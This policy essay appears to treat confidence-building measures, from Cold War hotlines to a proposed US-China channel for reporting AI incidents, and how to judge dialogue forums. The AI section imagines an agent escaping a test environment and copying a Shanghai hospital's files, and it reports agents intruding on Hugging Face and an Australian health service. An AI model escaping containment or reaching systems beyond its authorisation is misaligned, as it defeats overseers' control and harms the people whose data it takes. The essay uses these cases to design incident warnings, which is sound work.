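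The hotline was useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft from a carrier towards it. Soviet commanders might have thought that the United States was entering the war, so President Johnson told Moscow by hotline that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Soviet forces could watch where the aircraft flew, so Moscow could partly check his claim. But an emergency line can carry threats as quickly as reassurance. Two days after Johnson's message, the Soviet prime minister, Kosygin, used the same line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting.

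The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement was meant to make encounters between Soviet and American warships less dangerous. The ships often shadowed each other at close range, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. Under the agreement, crews may not aim guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships in mock attacks, or shine searchlights at their bridges. They use agreed signals to show their intentions, and each navy gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. The agreement doesn't limit how many ships a navy has or where they may sail.

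American and Soviet naval officers met every year to review incidents, and they kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Sean Lynn-Jones, in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), gives some of the credit to the lack of publicity and to the sailors' shared interest in avoiding collisions. But the agreement could not settle political disputes. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the two governments disagreed about the right to sail there.

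The United States and China have a weaker equivalent, a 1998 agreement under which their armed forces consult about safety at sea and in the air. China suspended the meetings in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The two navies went twenty months without these meetings, at a time when a collision would have been especially dangerous.

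In the Stockholm Document of 1986, 35 European and North American states agreed on precise thresholds for military exercises.

| Size of an exercise on land | What the state had to do |
|---|---|
| 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Notify the other states 42 days ahead |
| 17,000 troops | Invite observers from the other states |
| More than 40,000 troops | List it in a calendar by 15 November of the previous year |
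| More than 75,000 troops | Announce it two calendar years ahead |

A state that suspected a breach could demand an inspection. The other state had to answer within 24 hours and let the inspectors in within 36 hours of the request. It could not refuse unless it had already accepted three inspections that year. In August 1987 American officers used this right to inspect a Soviet exercise near Minsk. The thresholds worked because the numbers in a notice referred to things inspectors could see and count, such as tanks.

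States can still exploit a precise threshold. A later agreement lowered the threshold for inviting observers to 13,000 troops, and in 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for a joint exercise. Many Western officials thought the real number was far higher. The rules also exempted exercises that commanders called without warning their own troops, as long as the state gave notice when the exercise began. In February 2022 Ukraine formally asked Russia to explain the forces near its border, and Russia did not answer. The agreement did not prevent the invasion, but it allowed other governments to cite Russia's silence as evidence.

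The yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention had none of this precision. Since 1987 the convention's parties have agreed to exchange information each April on subjects such as high-security laboratories, defensive research programmes and unusual outbreaks of disease. Fewer than half of the parties submitted declarations in any given year until the early 2020s, when the share reached about half. Nobody checks the declarations, and the Soviet Union filed them while running a secret weapons programme that Russia declared only in 1992.

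A low return rate also makes a missing form less informative. Suppose 95 per cent of honest states file, along with 60 per cent of states with something to hide. A state with something to hide is then eight times as likely to miss the deadline as an honest state (40 per cent against 5), so a missing form deserves a closer look. If only 50 per cent of honest states and 40 per cent of the others file, the ratio falls to 1.2 (60 per cent against 50). Most missing forms then come from ministries that are short of staff, and analysts learn almost nothing from them. Even a completed American form would not have convinced Soviet officials who were sure the Americans had kept their own biological weapons.

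### A directory for cyber incidents

Those four agreements were between states that already had embassies and military attachés and watched each other closely. If servers in Uruguay are used to attack Ghana's power grid, a Ghanaian official may not know whom to call. UN members agreed by consensus in 2023 to create a directory of contact points for such cases, and it opened in May 2024. Each government can name a diplomat, a technical specialist or both as its contact. More than a hundred states had joined by 2025.

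The UN's disarmament office sends test messages to see whether the contacts answer. This small check, which the biological declarations lack, catches the most common fault in any emergency system, which is that the person listed has changed jobs. But joining is voluntary, and a contact who receives a real alert has no duty to investigate it or share what they find.

The directory is also much easier to set up than separate lines. Linking every pair of the UN's 193 members would take 193 × 192 / 2 = 18,528 lines, while a directory needs 193 entries.

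### What experts have proposed for AI

In *AI and International Stability*, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre (2021) adapted Cold War confidence-building measures to military AI. They suggested an agreement on incidents between autonomous vehicles, modelled on the one for ships. An uncrewed boat may not respond to a badly sent warning signal that a human captain could recognise, or it may respond in a way its designers did not expect. Navies could agree on how such boats should behave when they meet, and mark them so that a foreign captain knows there is no crew to hail. Horowitz and Scharre also proposed keeping autonomous systems out of certain areas, sharing information on how armed forces test AI, and keeping humans in strict control of nuclear launches.

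On the civilian side, OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop in 2023. Its proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, discuss six measures: crisis hotlines, incident sharing, system cards (documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and limits), labels that show where content came from, joint exercises, and shared data and tests. Companies build most of the models, so the participants thought companies would have to do much of this work. The proposals would mostly leave companies, including OpenAI, free to release what they like.

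The 2023 report *AI and International Security*, from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), separates faults in the technology, such as poor safety, weak security and operators who trust a system too much, from effects on relations between states, such as miscalculation, escalation and proliferation. This distinction helps governments choose a measure that fits the risk. A hotline, for example, can help with a miscalculation during a crisis, when a system card would be of little use to leaders, but it does nothing to stop the spread of a dangerous model.

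The measures also differ in how much they tell a rival and what he could do with it.

| Measure | What the other side learns | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency line | That something has gone wrong, and the sender's explanation | The sender may lie; silence may look hostile |
| Incident sharing | How systems fail | The report may show a rival which weakness to attack |
| System cards | What a model can do | The developer chooses what to include |
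| Joint exercises | How the other side's officials would react | Officials reveal their procedures, or act out false ones |
| Shared tests | How a state judges danger | Developers may train models on the tests |
| Content labels | Which system made a picture or text | Forgers can remove or copy the label |
| Rules for autonomous vehicles | How a drone will respond at close range | A rival can exploit predictable behaviour |
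| Marking uncrewed vehicles | Where there are no people aboard | A rival may attack more readily when nobody would die |
| Areas closed to autonomous systems | Where drones should not be | A rival cannot easily tell autonomous drones from piloted ones |

States could reduce the risk of sharing incidents by withholding the details of a fault until it is repaired. A company that reports an intrusion on the first day needs to say only that its AI agent was responsible and how to block it. It can explain the underlying fault a month later, after repairing it. This is harder for military systems, because an army may need years to repair a weapon and will not want to admit the fault before then.

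Most of these proposals lack a threshold as easy to count as 13,000 soldiers. A government could promise to report every "serious" AI incident and later say, with some justification, that none had been serious. An emergency line is the easiest measure to start with because it requires no disclosure until something happens, and it is the one Washington and Beijing have chosen.

### Official talks between the United States and China

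The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to them in November 2023. White House and State Department officials raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation, led by the foreign ministry, complained about American restrictions on its technology. Each side published its own account, and the Biden administration ended without a second round.

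Ryan Hass of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue blames poor preparation for this "shambolic" effort. He told Brookings that both governments should agree on the agenda and on what they expect to achieve before they meet. Poor preparation can also damage trust. A delegation that expects to discuss safety tests but instead hears complaints about chip exports may conclude that the other side never meant to discuss safety.

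Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials argued the talks would also show Washington more of China's advances and weaknesses. That is a sound reason to attend, but the argument is public and may lead Chinese officials to say less.

On 20 September, US and Chinese economic officials discussed a communication channel for AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led this round, the first within the trade consultations. Trump and Xi approved the results at their Washington summit that week, and each government then published its own text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

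| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Subject of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese text did not use the term. The difference could matter if an ordinary program, such as a hospital's faulty scheduling software, caused an accident, because an American official could say that it was not "super intelligence" and needed no warning. Otherwise it may not matter, since Trump just prefers a different term for the same technology. The governments could remove the doubt by defining an incident without either term, for example by the damage it causes.

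In November, Bessent told an audience in New York that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. China's public summary of the agreement did not list this exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). After Geneva, this gap between the two sides' expectations deserves attention.

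Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American chip controls. Xi called for closer communication on AI risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times (2026). Ng (2026) described a friendly meeting that left the chip disputes unresolved.

Bessent announced the understanding on military AI in a television interview the next day and described it in two ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone choosing which truck to hit, while the second might cover only the decision to start a campaign. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen,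 2026) reports that over a week later, neither government had said how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations, which Bessent's second version does not rule out.

It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th and that officials were preparing the agenda in person and online. On 24 November, Caixin still reported only that the next dialogue was due that month. By early December there was no public report that it had taken place. The two governments could also count the conversation between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen as the November exchange, but that conversation lasted an hour, also covered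 trade and Taiwan, and could not replace a meeting of specialists. The only round known to have taken place was in September, led by a cabinet minister and a vice-premier. There is no public record of technical staff meeting to write the rules of the channel.

Holding the AI talks within the trade consultations helps because those consultations are held often and both leaders care about them. But it also ties an emergency system to a tariff bargain, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If China walked out of the trade talks over new chip controls, it might have to decide whether to keep answering the AI line.

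The armed forces have their own channels. A military working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and officers discussed safety at sea in Shanghai while the presidents met in Shenzhen, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The September summit had also produced a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). These military groups have experience that the Treasury lacks, although they were set up to deal with ships and aircraft.

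### An AI agent in a hospital network

The hypothetical break-in at a Shanghai hospital shows how much remains to be decided. Suppose an American company is testing agents in what it believes is a closed environment. One agent escapes, finds a flaw in the hospital's network and starts copying files. Nobody ordered an attack, but six things have to happen before Beijing can be reasonably sure of that.

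| Step | What has to happen | Public US–China rule by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The hospital or the company notices, and traces the agent | None |
| Company report | The company tells the US government | None between the two states; some domestic rules |
| Threshold | Officials decide whether the incident is serious enough | None |
| Message | Washington sends a warning through the channel | Agreement to have a channel; no public rule on contents or staff |
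| Reply | Beijing confirms receipt and asks questions | None |
| Follow-up | The company stops the agent; both sides examine the cause | None |

The governments may have settled some of these points in private, but hospitals and companies have to carry out the first two steps, so they need to know the rules too.

Detecting the source of an attack could take longer than the crisis itself. OpenAI's technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face dates the attack to 11 to 13 July 2026, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The hospital in Shanghai would probably notice the attack first and see only that the traffic came from American servers. Chinese officials could then spend a week wondering about the attack before Washington knew it had happened.

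The company would next have to tell its government. Paul Triolo, the analyst, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic reporting systems, and he also expects them to need technical staff to run the function. California already requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a public authority within 24 hours. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident under the law if it causes death or injury. An agent that only copied files might therefore fall outside the law, and even an on-time report could reach the state government two weeks after the hospital found the intruder.

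The experts VOA interviewed would set the threshold for notification at different levels. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. By that standard, Washington should send a warning as soon as it learns that the agent is inside the network. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts a hospital down. Washington would then not send a warning while the agent was only copying files, but would do so once doctors could no longer open patients' records. The lower threshold gives earlier warnings but many more of them, and officials may miss a serious alert among the trivial ones. The Stockholm states dealt with a similar problem by having more than one threshold. For AI, unauthorised access to any hospital, power station or water system could require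 a short technical notice, while actual damage could require a call between senior officials. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would have incidents that affect nuclear command systems reported quickly to the two leaders.

The two sides have also not decided what the message would contain. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that it was unclear what kind of notice each would give. A useful first message would include the company's name, when the agent escaped, whether it is still active, and the addresses it is using, so that the hospital can block them. Washington could send all of this without explaining how the model works. The investor Stephen Wu asked who would be at each end of the line, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If the person in Beijing is a trade official,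 the list of addresses may take hours to reach anyone who can use it.

An emergency channel also depends on Beijing answering. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. He was making a political point, and could do so because no agreement required him to answer. A rule requiring a duty officer to confirm receipt within an hour, without commenting on blame, would give officials less reason to use silence as a protest.

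How far a warning would reassure Beijing depends on how reliably Washington sends them. Suppose Chinese officials at first see a 20 per cent chance that the intrusion is a deliberate attack. They believe that Washington would send a warning after 80 per cent of accidents, and would send a false one in 30 per cent of attacks to cover its tracks. If a warning arrives, the estimated chance of an attack falls to

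(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.086

or about 9 per cent. If no warning arrives, it rises to

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.467

or about 47 per cent. Once Beijing expects warnings, their absence is alarming.

Suppose that American companies often detect or report incidents late, so that Washington sends a warning after only 40 per cent of accidents. If Chinese officials know this, silence raises their estimate only to about 23 per cent. If they mistakenly expect a warning after 80 per cent of accidents, silence raises it to 47 per cent, and most accidents will be followed by silence. A channel can therefore make a crisis worse if governments announce it before they have the information to use it. This is the strongest argument for starting with company reporting and for telling the other side how slow that reporting is.

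Follow-up would show whether the first message was honest. Washington could supply the agent's logs within days, and Chinese engineers could compare them with the hospital's records. An attacker could forge the logs, but they would have to match records he had not seen. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information, which would certainly include a frontier model's logs. Regular reviews like those of the two navies would let specialists go through several cases at once, without rushing.

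The reverse case would be harder. Anyone can download many Chinese models and run them on a computer in a third country. If an agent built on one of them entered a hospital's computer network in Ohio, the developer might have no idea who was running it. Beijing could truthfully say that it knew nothing, but American officials would have to decide whether to believe that.

### Other states

A channel between two states protects other states only indirectly. Everyone benefits if it prevents a war between the United States and China, but the published texts do not require either country to warn a third. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. Australia, as an American ally, could ask Washington for an explanation, but a hospital in Kenya or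 Peru would be less likely to get one quickly.

States have expanded a duty to warn before, after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986. The Soviet authorities said nothing publicly for two days after the explosion, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation before any announcement. Five months later, governments adopted a convention requiring a state to notify others, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, of a nuclear accident that could send significant radiation across its borders. Radiation was easy to define and measure, which helped governments agree so quickly, but AI incidents still lack a comparable unit.

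Washington and Beijing could start by publishing their warning form and their definition of an incident. Other governments could then copy both without joining anything, and a warning from Brazil to India would give the same kinds of facts in the same order as one from Washington to Beijing. Governments could also send these warnings through the UN's cyber directory, since an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers is a cyber incident. The directory's technical contacts would need some training in AI, and its test messages could include an imaginary AI incident.

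This route also avoids some political obstacles. The United States rejects global governance of AI, but it joined the consensus on the cyber directory, and a directory makes no rules for companies. China wants the UN to be the main channel, and its spokesperson Guo Jiakun has described its talks with Washington as a contribution to AI "for good globally" (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). Beijing would therefore give up little by sharing the form with the UN.

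Information shared through a wider network would be less sensitive. An American official who might send Beijing the addresses an agent is using would hesitate to send them to a hundred governments, some of which might pass them to criminals before anyone had repaired the flaw. Officials could therefore send the details through the two-state channel and use the directory to send a shorter alert to every country whose systems were at risk.

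## What makes a forum effective

A dialogue forum is effective if states act less dangerously because of it. This is much harder to observe than what organisers usually count and report, such as delegations, sessions and signatures. For a dialogue on AI incidents, organisers could look for five kinds of result.

| Result | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Both countries send delegations | Read the list of participants |
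| Agreed text | Both sign a statement that incidents matter | Read the statement |
| Changed beliefs | American analysts think it more likely that Beijing would answer a warning | Ask them for an estimate before and after |
| Changed policy | Both governments staff an emergency line day and night | Check orders and budgets; send test messages |
| Reduced risk | An accident happens and nobody retaliates | Estimate what would have happened without the forum |

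Attendance and agreed texts are weak evidence of trust, though they are easy to count within a day of the meeting. A government may attend to protect its veto or to find out what its rival is doing, and it may sign a text because the wording creates no obligations. An untrustworthy state can do both as easily as a trustworthy one.

Changes in participants' beliefs are better evidence that a forum works, provided the new beliefs are accurate. Suppose analysts put the chance that the other side will answer a test message within an hour at 40 per cent before a meeting and 80 per cent after it. If the other side then answers nine tests out of ten within the hour, the meeting has made their estimate more accurate. If it answers only two, they trust the other side more but their estimate is less accurate than before. An exit survey that asked only whether their trust had increased would record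 a success in both cases.

Reduced risk matters most, but it is almost impossible to measure directly because serious crises are rare. If the chance of an AI crisis is 5 per cent a year, the chance of ten years without one is about 60 per cent. If a forum cuts the yearly risk to 4 per cent, that chance rises only to about 66 per cent. Ten years without a crisis would therefore be very weak evidence that the forum had worked, even though it had cut the yearly risk by a fifth. Evaluators have to rely mainly on changes in policy and beliefs instead.

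### Who gets the credit

A policy may change after a dialogue for unrelated reasons. Henry Kissinger attended several Pugwash meetings in the 1960s, which led to an invitation to Prague. There, in 1967, a Czech participant with intelligence connections told him that Moscow feared a rapprochement between the United States and China. Kissinger became national security adviser two years later and helped bring that rapprochement about. Founders Pledge, which retells the story from the historian Niall Ferguson, doubts that Pugwash made the difference. Kissinger knew the history of balance-of-power diplomacy well, and any adviser might have seen the opportunity after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969.

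Successes are also easier to remember than failures. Suppose that five in every hundred dialogues influence a government, and that people write up four of the five successes but only ten of the 95 failures. Successes would then make up four of the 14 published accounts, or 29 per cent, nearly six times the true rate. Writers on unofficial talks repeatedly cite Pugwash and the Israeli–Palestinian talks that led to the Oslo Accords of 1993. Founders Pledge admits that self-promotion makes some of the claims hard to judge.

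Better relations can also cause dialogue. *Oslo and Its Aftermath* (Çuhadar and Dayton, 2012) lists 79 unofficial Israeli–Palestinian projects between 1992 and 2004. Some aimed to produce a concrete result, such as a proposal for negotiators, and others to improve relationships.

| Period | Aimed at a result | Aimed at relationships | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Oslo | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| During the peace process | 28 | 14 | 2 |
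| After violence resumed in 2000 | 9 | 14 | 2 |

The last period was shorter than the one before, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the number of relationship projects did not fall. Organisers seem to have held more talks aimed at negotiators when there were negotiations to influence. If so, years with many such talks would show more progress than years with few, even if the talks had contributed nothing to it.

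Few researchers have tried to separate these effects. De Vries and Maoz, in *Tracking for peace*, note that scholars have rarely examined the political impact of unofficial talks, despite the large number of meetings. Organisers could help by writing down beforehand which official they hope to influence, on what question and by when. An evaluator could then compare the subjects the dialogue covered with similar ones it left out. For example, a dialogue might cover incident reports but not model testing. If two governments then changed their rules only on incident reports, that would be stronger evidence of the dialogue's influence than if they had changed their rules on both.

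### How ideas reach negotiators

Herbert Kelman, who ran the Israeli–Palestinian workshops, thought unofficial talks could prepare for official ones by training future negotiators, supplying ideas, and creating a political climate in which governments could negotiate. Researchers can check lists of delegates to see whether participants later became negotiators, and can sometimes trace ideas through documents. Claims about the political climate are much harder to test, so organisers with no other results to show can easily make them.

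Çuhadar (2009), in *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy*, studied four Israeli–Palestinian initiatives on water and Jerusalem. They affected the negotiation process, for example through what participants learned, more than its outcome. She found one case in which an initiative influenced the outcome. In that case, the organisers had passed on their work effectively, and two conditions outside their control were also met: the negotiators were open to outside information, and the political will existed.

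Çuhadar and Dayton interviewed dialogue practitioners and held two workshops with them, and found that most had only vague notions of how participants would influence their governments. They favoured inviting the "right" people and hoping that they would pass the ideas on. Direct contact with official negotiators or mediators seemed to work better, as did getting participants into the official delegations, often as advisers. One Israeli group that had organised talks on Jerusalem briefed the American mediators before and during the Camp David summit of 2000. The mediators tried out some of its ideas in the negotiations, but the summit ended without an agreement.

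These findings come mainly from people describing their own work, in a conflict between two unequal parties who lived side by side. They are still useful for AI forums because they identify a common failure that organisers can avoid. *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (Paffenholz, 2023) uses the wars in Yemen and Syria to develop a framework for planning and assessing transfer.

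Peter Jones, who has run many unofficial talks and wrote a handbook on them in 2015, focuses on how facilitators can help during meetings. They can supply facts or concepts, point out misunderstandings between participants, or comment on how the meeting is going. In one of his meetings, each side believed that its own politics was messy and the other side's was orderly, so each waited for the other to act first. Jones broke the deadlock by pointing out that they saw each other the same way. American and Chinese delegates could easily make the same mistake about each other's AI companies. But Jones can report only what seemed to work for him, and he cannot know how the same meetings would have gone without his help.

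### Pledges kept and prejudices reduced

Summits leave behind public promises, which outsiders can check. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has done this for decades, and a sister group does the same for the G20, which includes China, Russia and India. Researchers choose some of the commitments from each summit and give every member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure. They turn the average score *s* into a percentage:

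compliance = 50 × (*s* + 1)

The long-run averages are roughly three quarters for the G7 and 70 per cent for the G20. These figures can overstate the share of promises that members fully keep, because a partly kept promise scores 0, which converts to 50 per cent. A government could get 75 per cent by fully keeping half its promises and partly keeping the rest, or by fully keeping three quarters and ignoring the others. The difference matters to a rival, because a government that ignores a quarter of its promises might ignore the one the rival cares about most.

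High compliance may also reflect easy promises. If a government pledges to "support" AI research that it already funds, it will score +1 without changing anything. The scores are therefore more informative when a pledge is specific and goes against what the government was already doing. The count of companies that published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit has the same problem, since a company could publish a weak one. Even so, scoring promises every year takes little effort, and nobody yet keeps a comparable record for the AI summits.

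Research on personal contact draws on much more data. Pettigrew and Tropp's *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (2006) combined 713 samples from 515 studies and linked contact to lower prejudice. The mean correlation was about −0.21, which implies that differences in contact account for only about 4 per cent of the variation in prejudice. The more rigorous studies found larger effects, and experiments averaged about −0.33. The result did not seem to be due to tolerant people seeking out contact or to journals preferring positive findings. It is good evidence that contact reduces prejudice at least a little.

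Reduced prejudice among delegates is only weak evidence that a meeting will make their governments trust each other. A Chinese official might lose every prejudice against Americans and still think that the US government intends to stay ahead in AI. Any change in attitude also has to spread beyond the delegates.

Çuhadar and Dayton, in *The Social Psychology of Identity and Inter-group Conflict*, explain why that step often fails. Contact works best when participants have equal status, share a goal, depend on each other to reach it, and have institutional support, which governments in a dispute may not provide. Participants may also decide that the people they have met are exceptions. One Israeli called the Palestinians in his group the "crème de la crème", and a Palestinian said the Israelis at the negotiating table were far more suspicious than the academics he knew from private talks. Pettigrew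 and Tropp found that the effects of contact usually do extend to the whole group. The two findings are compatible if unofficial talks attract unusually moderate people.

### Advice for organisers of AI safety dialogues

Guest and colleagues wrote their 2023 guide for meetings where mostly technical experts from China, the United States and elsewhere discuss the danger that advanced AI might escape human control. The guide recommends making these meetings more like joint research than bargaining. It advises facilitators to ask open questions, restate a view before answering it, and move to a small working group when the main group is stuck. It also advises organisers to explain how much influence each participant has at home. Otherwise, if an engineer argues for caution and her company then releases a risky model, the other participants may think she deceived them when nobody at the company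 had listened to her.

The guide also recommends publishing a summary after the meeting. Experts in each country may oppose safety rules because they assume the other country would never adopt any, and a joint summary could correct that assumption. The organisers should also have a glossary, since some AI safety terms have slightly different meanings in English and Chinese. Writing it could be the group's first joint task.

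Guest and colleagues base this advice on three kinds of evidence. They looked at three earlier cases: Pugwash, a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California on the hazards of altering DNA, and a series of workshops on AI ethics that began in 2019. They also used handbooks on unofficial talks, including Jones's, but these handbooks deal mainly with violent conflicts. Finally, they drew on their own experience, which they say is limited when it comes to safety dialogues. Asilomar led to rules that American research agencies adopted, but it is a poor model for rivals because only 12 of its 139 participants came from institutions in countries that were not American allies. The guide is best read as a sensible but untested starting point.

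### Nine conditions

**Access to decision makers** is the factor best supported by evidence. Pugwash's influence depended on Soviet scientists who could reach the leadership, and the Israeli–Palestinian research also suggests that access matters. Both sides need it, however. Çuhadar found that an imbalance in how people and ideas moved from unofficial talks into negotiations was a barrier. If Chinese participants brief a ministry and Americans only publish essays, the Chinese government learns about American thinking but the US government learns little in return. Participants close to power also have more reason to repeat the official line.

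Organisers often want the same people to attend over several years. If ten Americans and ten Chinese meet five times, keeping the same participants lets 100 cross-national pairs meet five times each, while replacing everyone each time lets 500 pairs meet once. Research on contact supports repeated meetings, and Founders Pledge thinks a dialogue may need its early sessions to exchange information before it can solve problems. But nearly half of the practitioners whom Çuhadar and Dayton interviewed worried about meeting only the "usual suspects", who already favoured peace.

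Researchers disagree about who should take part. Guest and colleagues recommend people willing to look beyond official positions. Çuhadar and Dayton argue that such people help at first but have limited effect later, because neither side sees them as typical. A dialogue could begin with moderates and add sceptics once it has established working routines. A hawkish American who returned from Beijing convinced that a Chinese safety test was serious would persuade colleagues whom a known advocate of cooperation could not.

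**Privacy** lets participants admit doubts, but it also lets them avoid responsibility for what they say. The organisers of the Pugwash conferences thought privacy was essential. Paul Berg, the main organiser of the Asilomar conference, believed that inviting journalists made its recommendations more legitimate, because nobody could dismiss them as the work of a secret meeting. Privacy is probably more useful while participants are exploring a problem, and publicity is probably more useful once they want others to accept an answer.

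A **narrow technical subject** gives participants a question that evidence can settle, though the seismologists of 1959 still divided along national lines. The goodwill it creates may also be limited to the people taking part. Israeli and Palestinian water specialists worked together for nine years and came to see themselves as one professional group, but as the violence worsened, their good opinion of each other did not extend to the other nation as a whole.

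The main evidence in AI that an **agreed agenda** helps is Ryan Hass's account of the failed 2024 Geneva talks. Hass takes part in an unofficial dialogue and may be inclined to find fault with the official one. The lesson is plausible but rests on a single case. An agenda can also be too rigid. Guest and colleagues want participants to shape the discussion, since people are more likely to defend an idea they helped to create.

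A **permanent secretariat** can keep records, follow up on unanswered questions and remind new delegates what their predecessors promised. It could also connect separate forums. Organisers of Israeli–Palestinian projects were often only vaguely aware of other projects, and some said that competition for donors discouraged them from cooperating. No study in this field isolates the effect of a secretariat, which is hard to do because forums that governments value are more likely to get money for one. Staff whose jobs depend on a forum also have a reason to keep it going after it has stopped being useful.

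Guest and colleagues suggest Singapore and Switzerland as neutral hosts, since both have fairly good relations with Washington and Beijing. Practical matters may be more important than symbolism when choosing a host. Visa problems, for example, kept some scientists away from Pugwash. Neutral funding matters too. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because Americans saw Cyrus Eaton, who paid for much of it, as sympathetic to communism. Yet the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union completed the 1963 test ban in Moscow, so governments that want an agreement can reach one without neutral ground.

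A forum benefits from **members who control the technology** when it needs them to act. Engineers who run a frontier model can say whether a proposed warning system would work, and their employers can put it in place. Control matters less for spreading an argument, which the Pugwash scientists did without commanding any missiles. Members who control the technology also have the strongest commercial interests and the most secrets they could reveal.

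A **route to verification** can make an agreement possible between states that still distrust each other. The work of the Group of Scientific Experts is strong evidence of this in seismology. The evidence is thin for AI because most verification methods are still proposals.

The table compares six forums. "Partly" means a forum met a condition only for some members or meetings, or only as a proposal. A question mark means there is too little public evidence to judge. The entries are rough judgements based on the public record.

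| Condition | Pugwash | Scientific Experts | IDAIS | Brookings–Tsinghua | UN Global Dialogue | US–China official talks | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to decision makers | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Fairly good |
| Same people over years | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Cuts both ways |
| Privacy | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Cuts both ways |
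| Narrow technical subject | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Cuts both ways |
| Agreed agenda | ? | Yes | ? | ? | Yes | Partly | Thin |
| Permanent secretariat | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | ? | Thin |
| Neutral host | Partly | Yes | Partly | ? | Yes | Partly | Thin |
| Members who control the technology | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | Cuts both ways |
| Route to verification | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Good for seismology, thin for AI |

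The number of conditions a forum meets is a poor measure of its effectiveness. The Group of Scientific Experts met almost every condition and still waited about twenty years for a treaty, because governments did not want one sooner. The conditions also depend on each other. For example, a secretariat adds little to a forum without access to officials, because governments will not use the records it keeps.

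### Harms and safeguards

Talks about safety, like joint testing, can spread knowledge that helps people build more capable AI. Guest and colleagues list three possible harms: companies may not let their staff attend, progress may speed up everywhere, and more groups may become able to build dangerous systems. They think the added risk is small, since researchers who want to share a method can already publish it, and those who want to keep it secret will be especially careful in front of a rival. They propose selecting participants carefully, focusing on concepts, and setting written rules against sharing technical specifics. They also suggest leaving out researchers who work on the most capable models when a meeting does not need them. This last safeguard conflicts with the case for inviting people who control the technology, so organisers should decide what a session is for before choosing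 whom to invite.

A less obvious risk is that warnings about powerful AI can make people keener for their own side to have it, a reaction Guest and colleagues have seen. An official who hears that a model could disable a power grid, for example, may ask for a bigger budget. The guide advises facilitators to focus on accidents that would hurt everyone and to spend little time on military uses. That would make some meetings safer, but a dialogue about preventing war cannot follow this advice because it has to discuss military uses.

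**Intelligence collection** is harder to prevent. One person told Founders Pledge that some dialogues were "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security and other bodies. Some of this collection is useful, because a reassuring fact may reach Beijing faster in an intelligence report than through a published summary. The danger is that participants will reveal too much by accident over dinner. Founders Pledge recommends warning them beforehand that their counterparts may report everything, and putting certain subjects off limits. American delegates who know that a Chinese colleague will write a report can choose what information to pass on.

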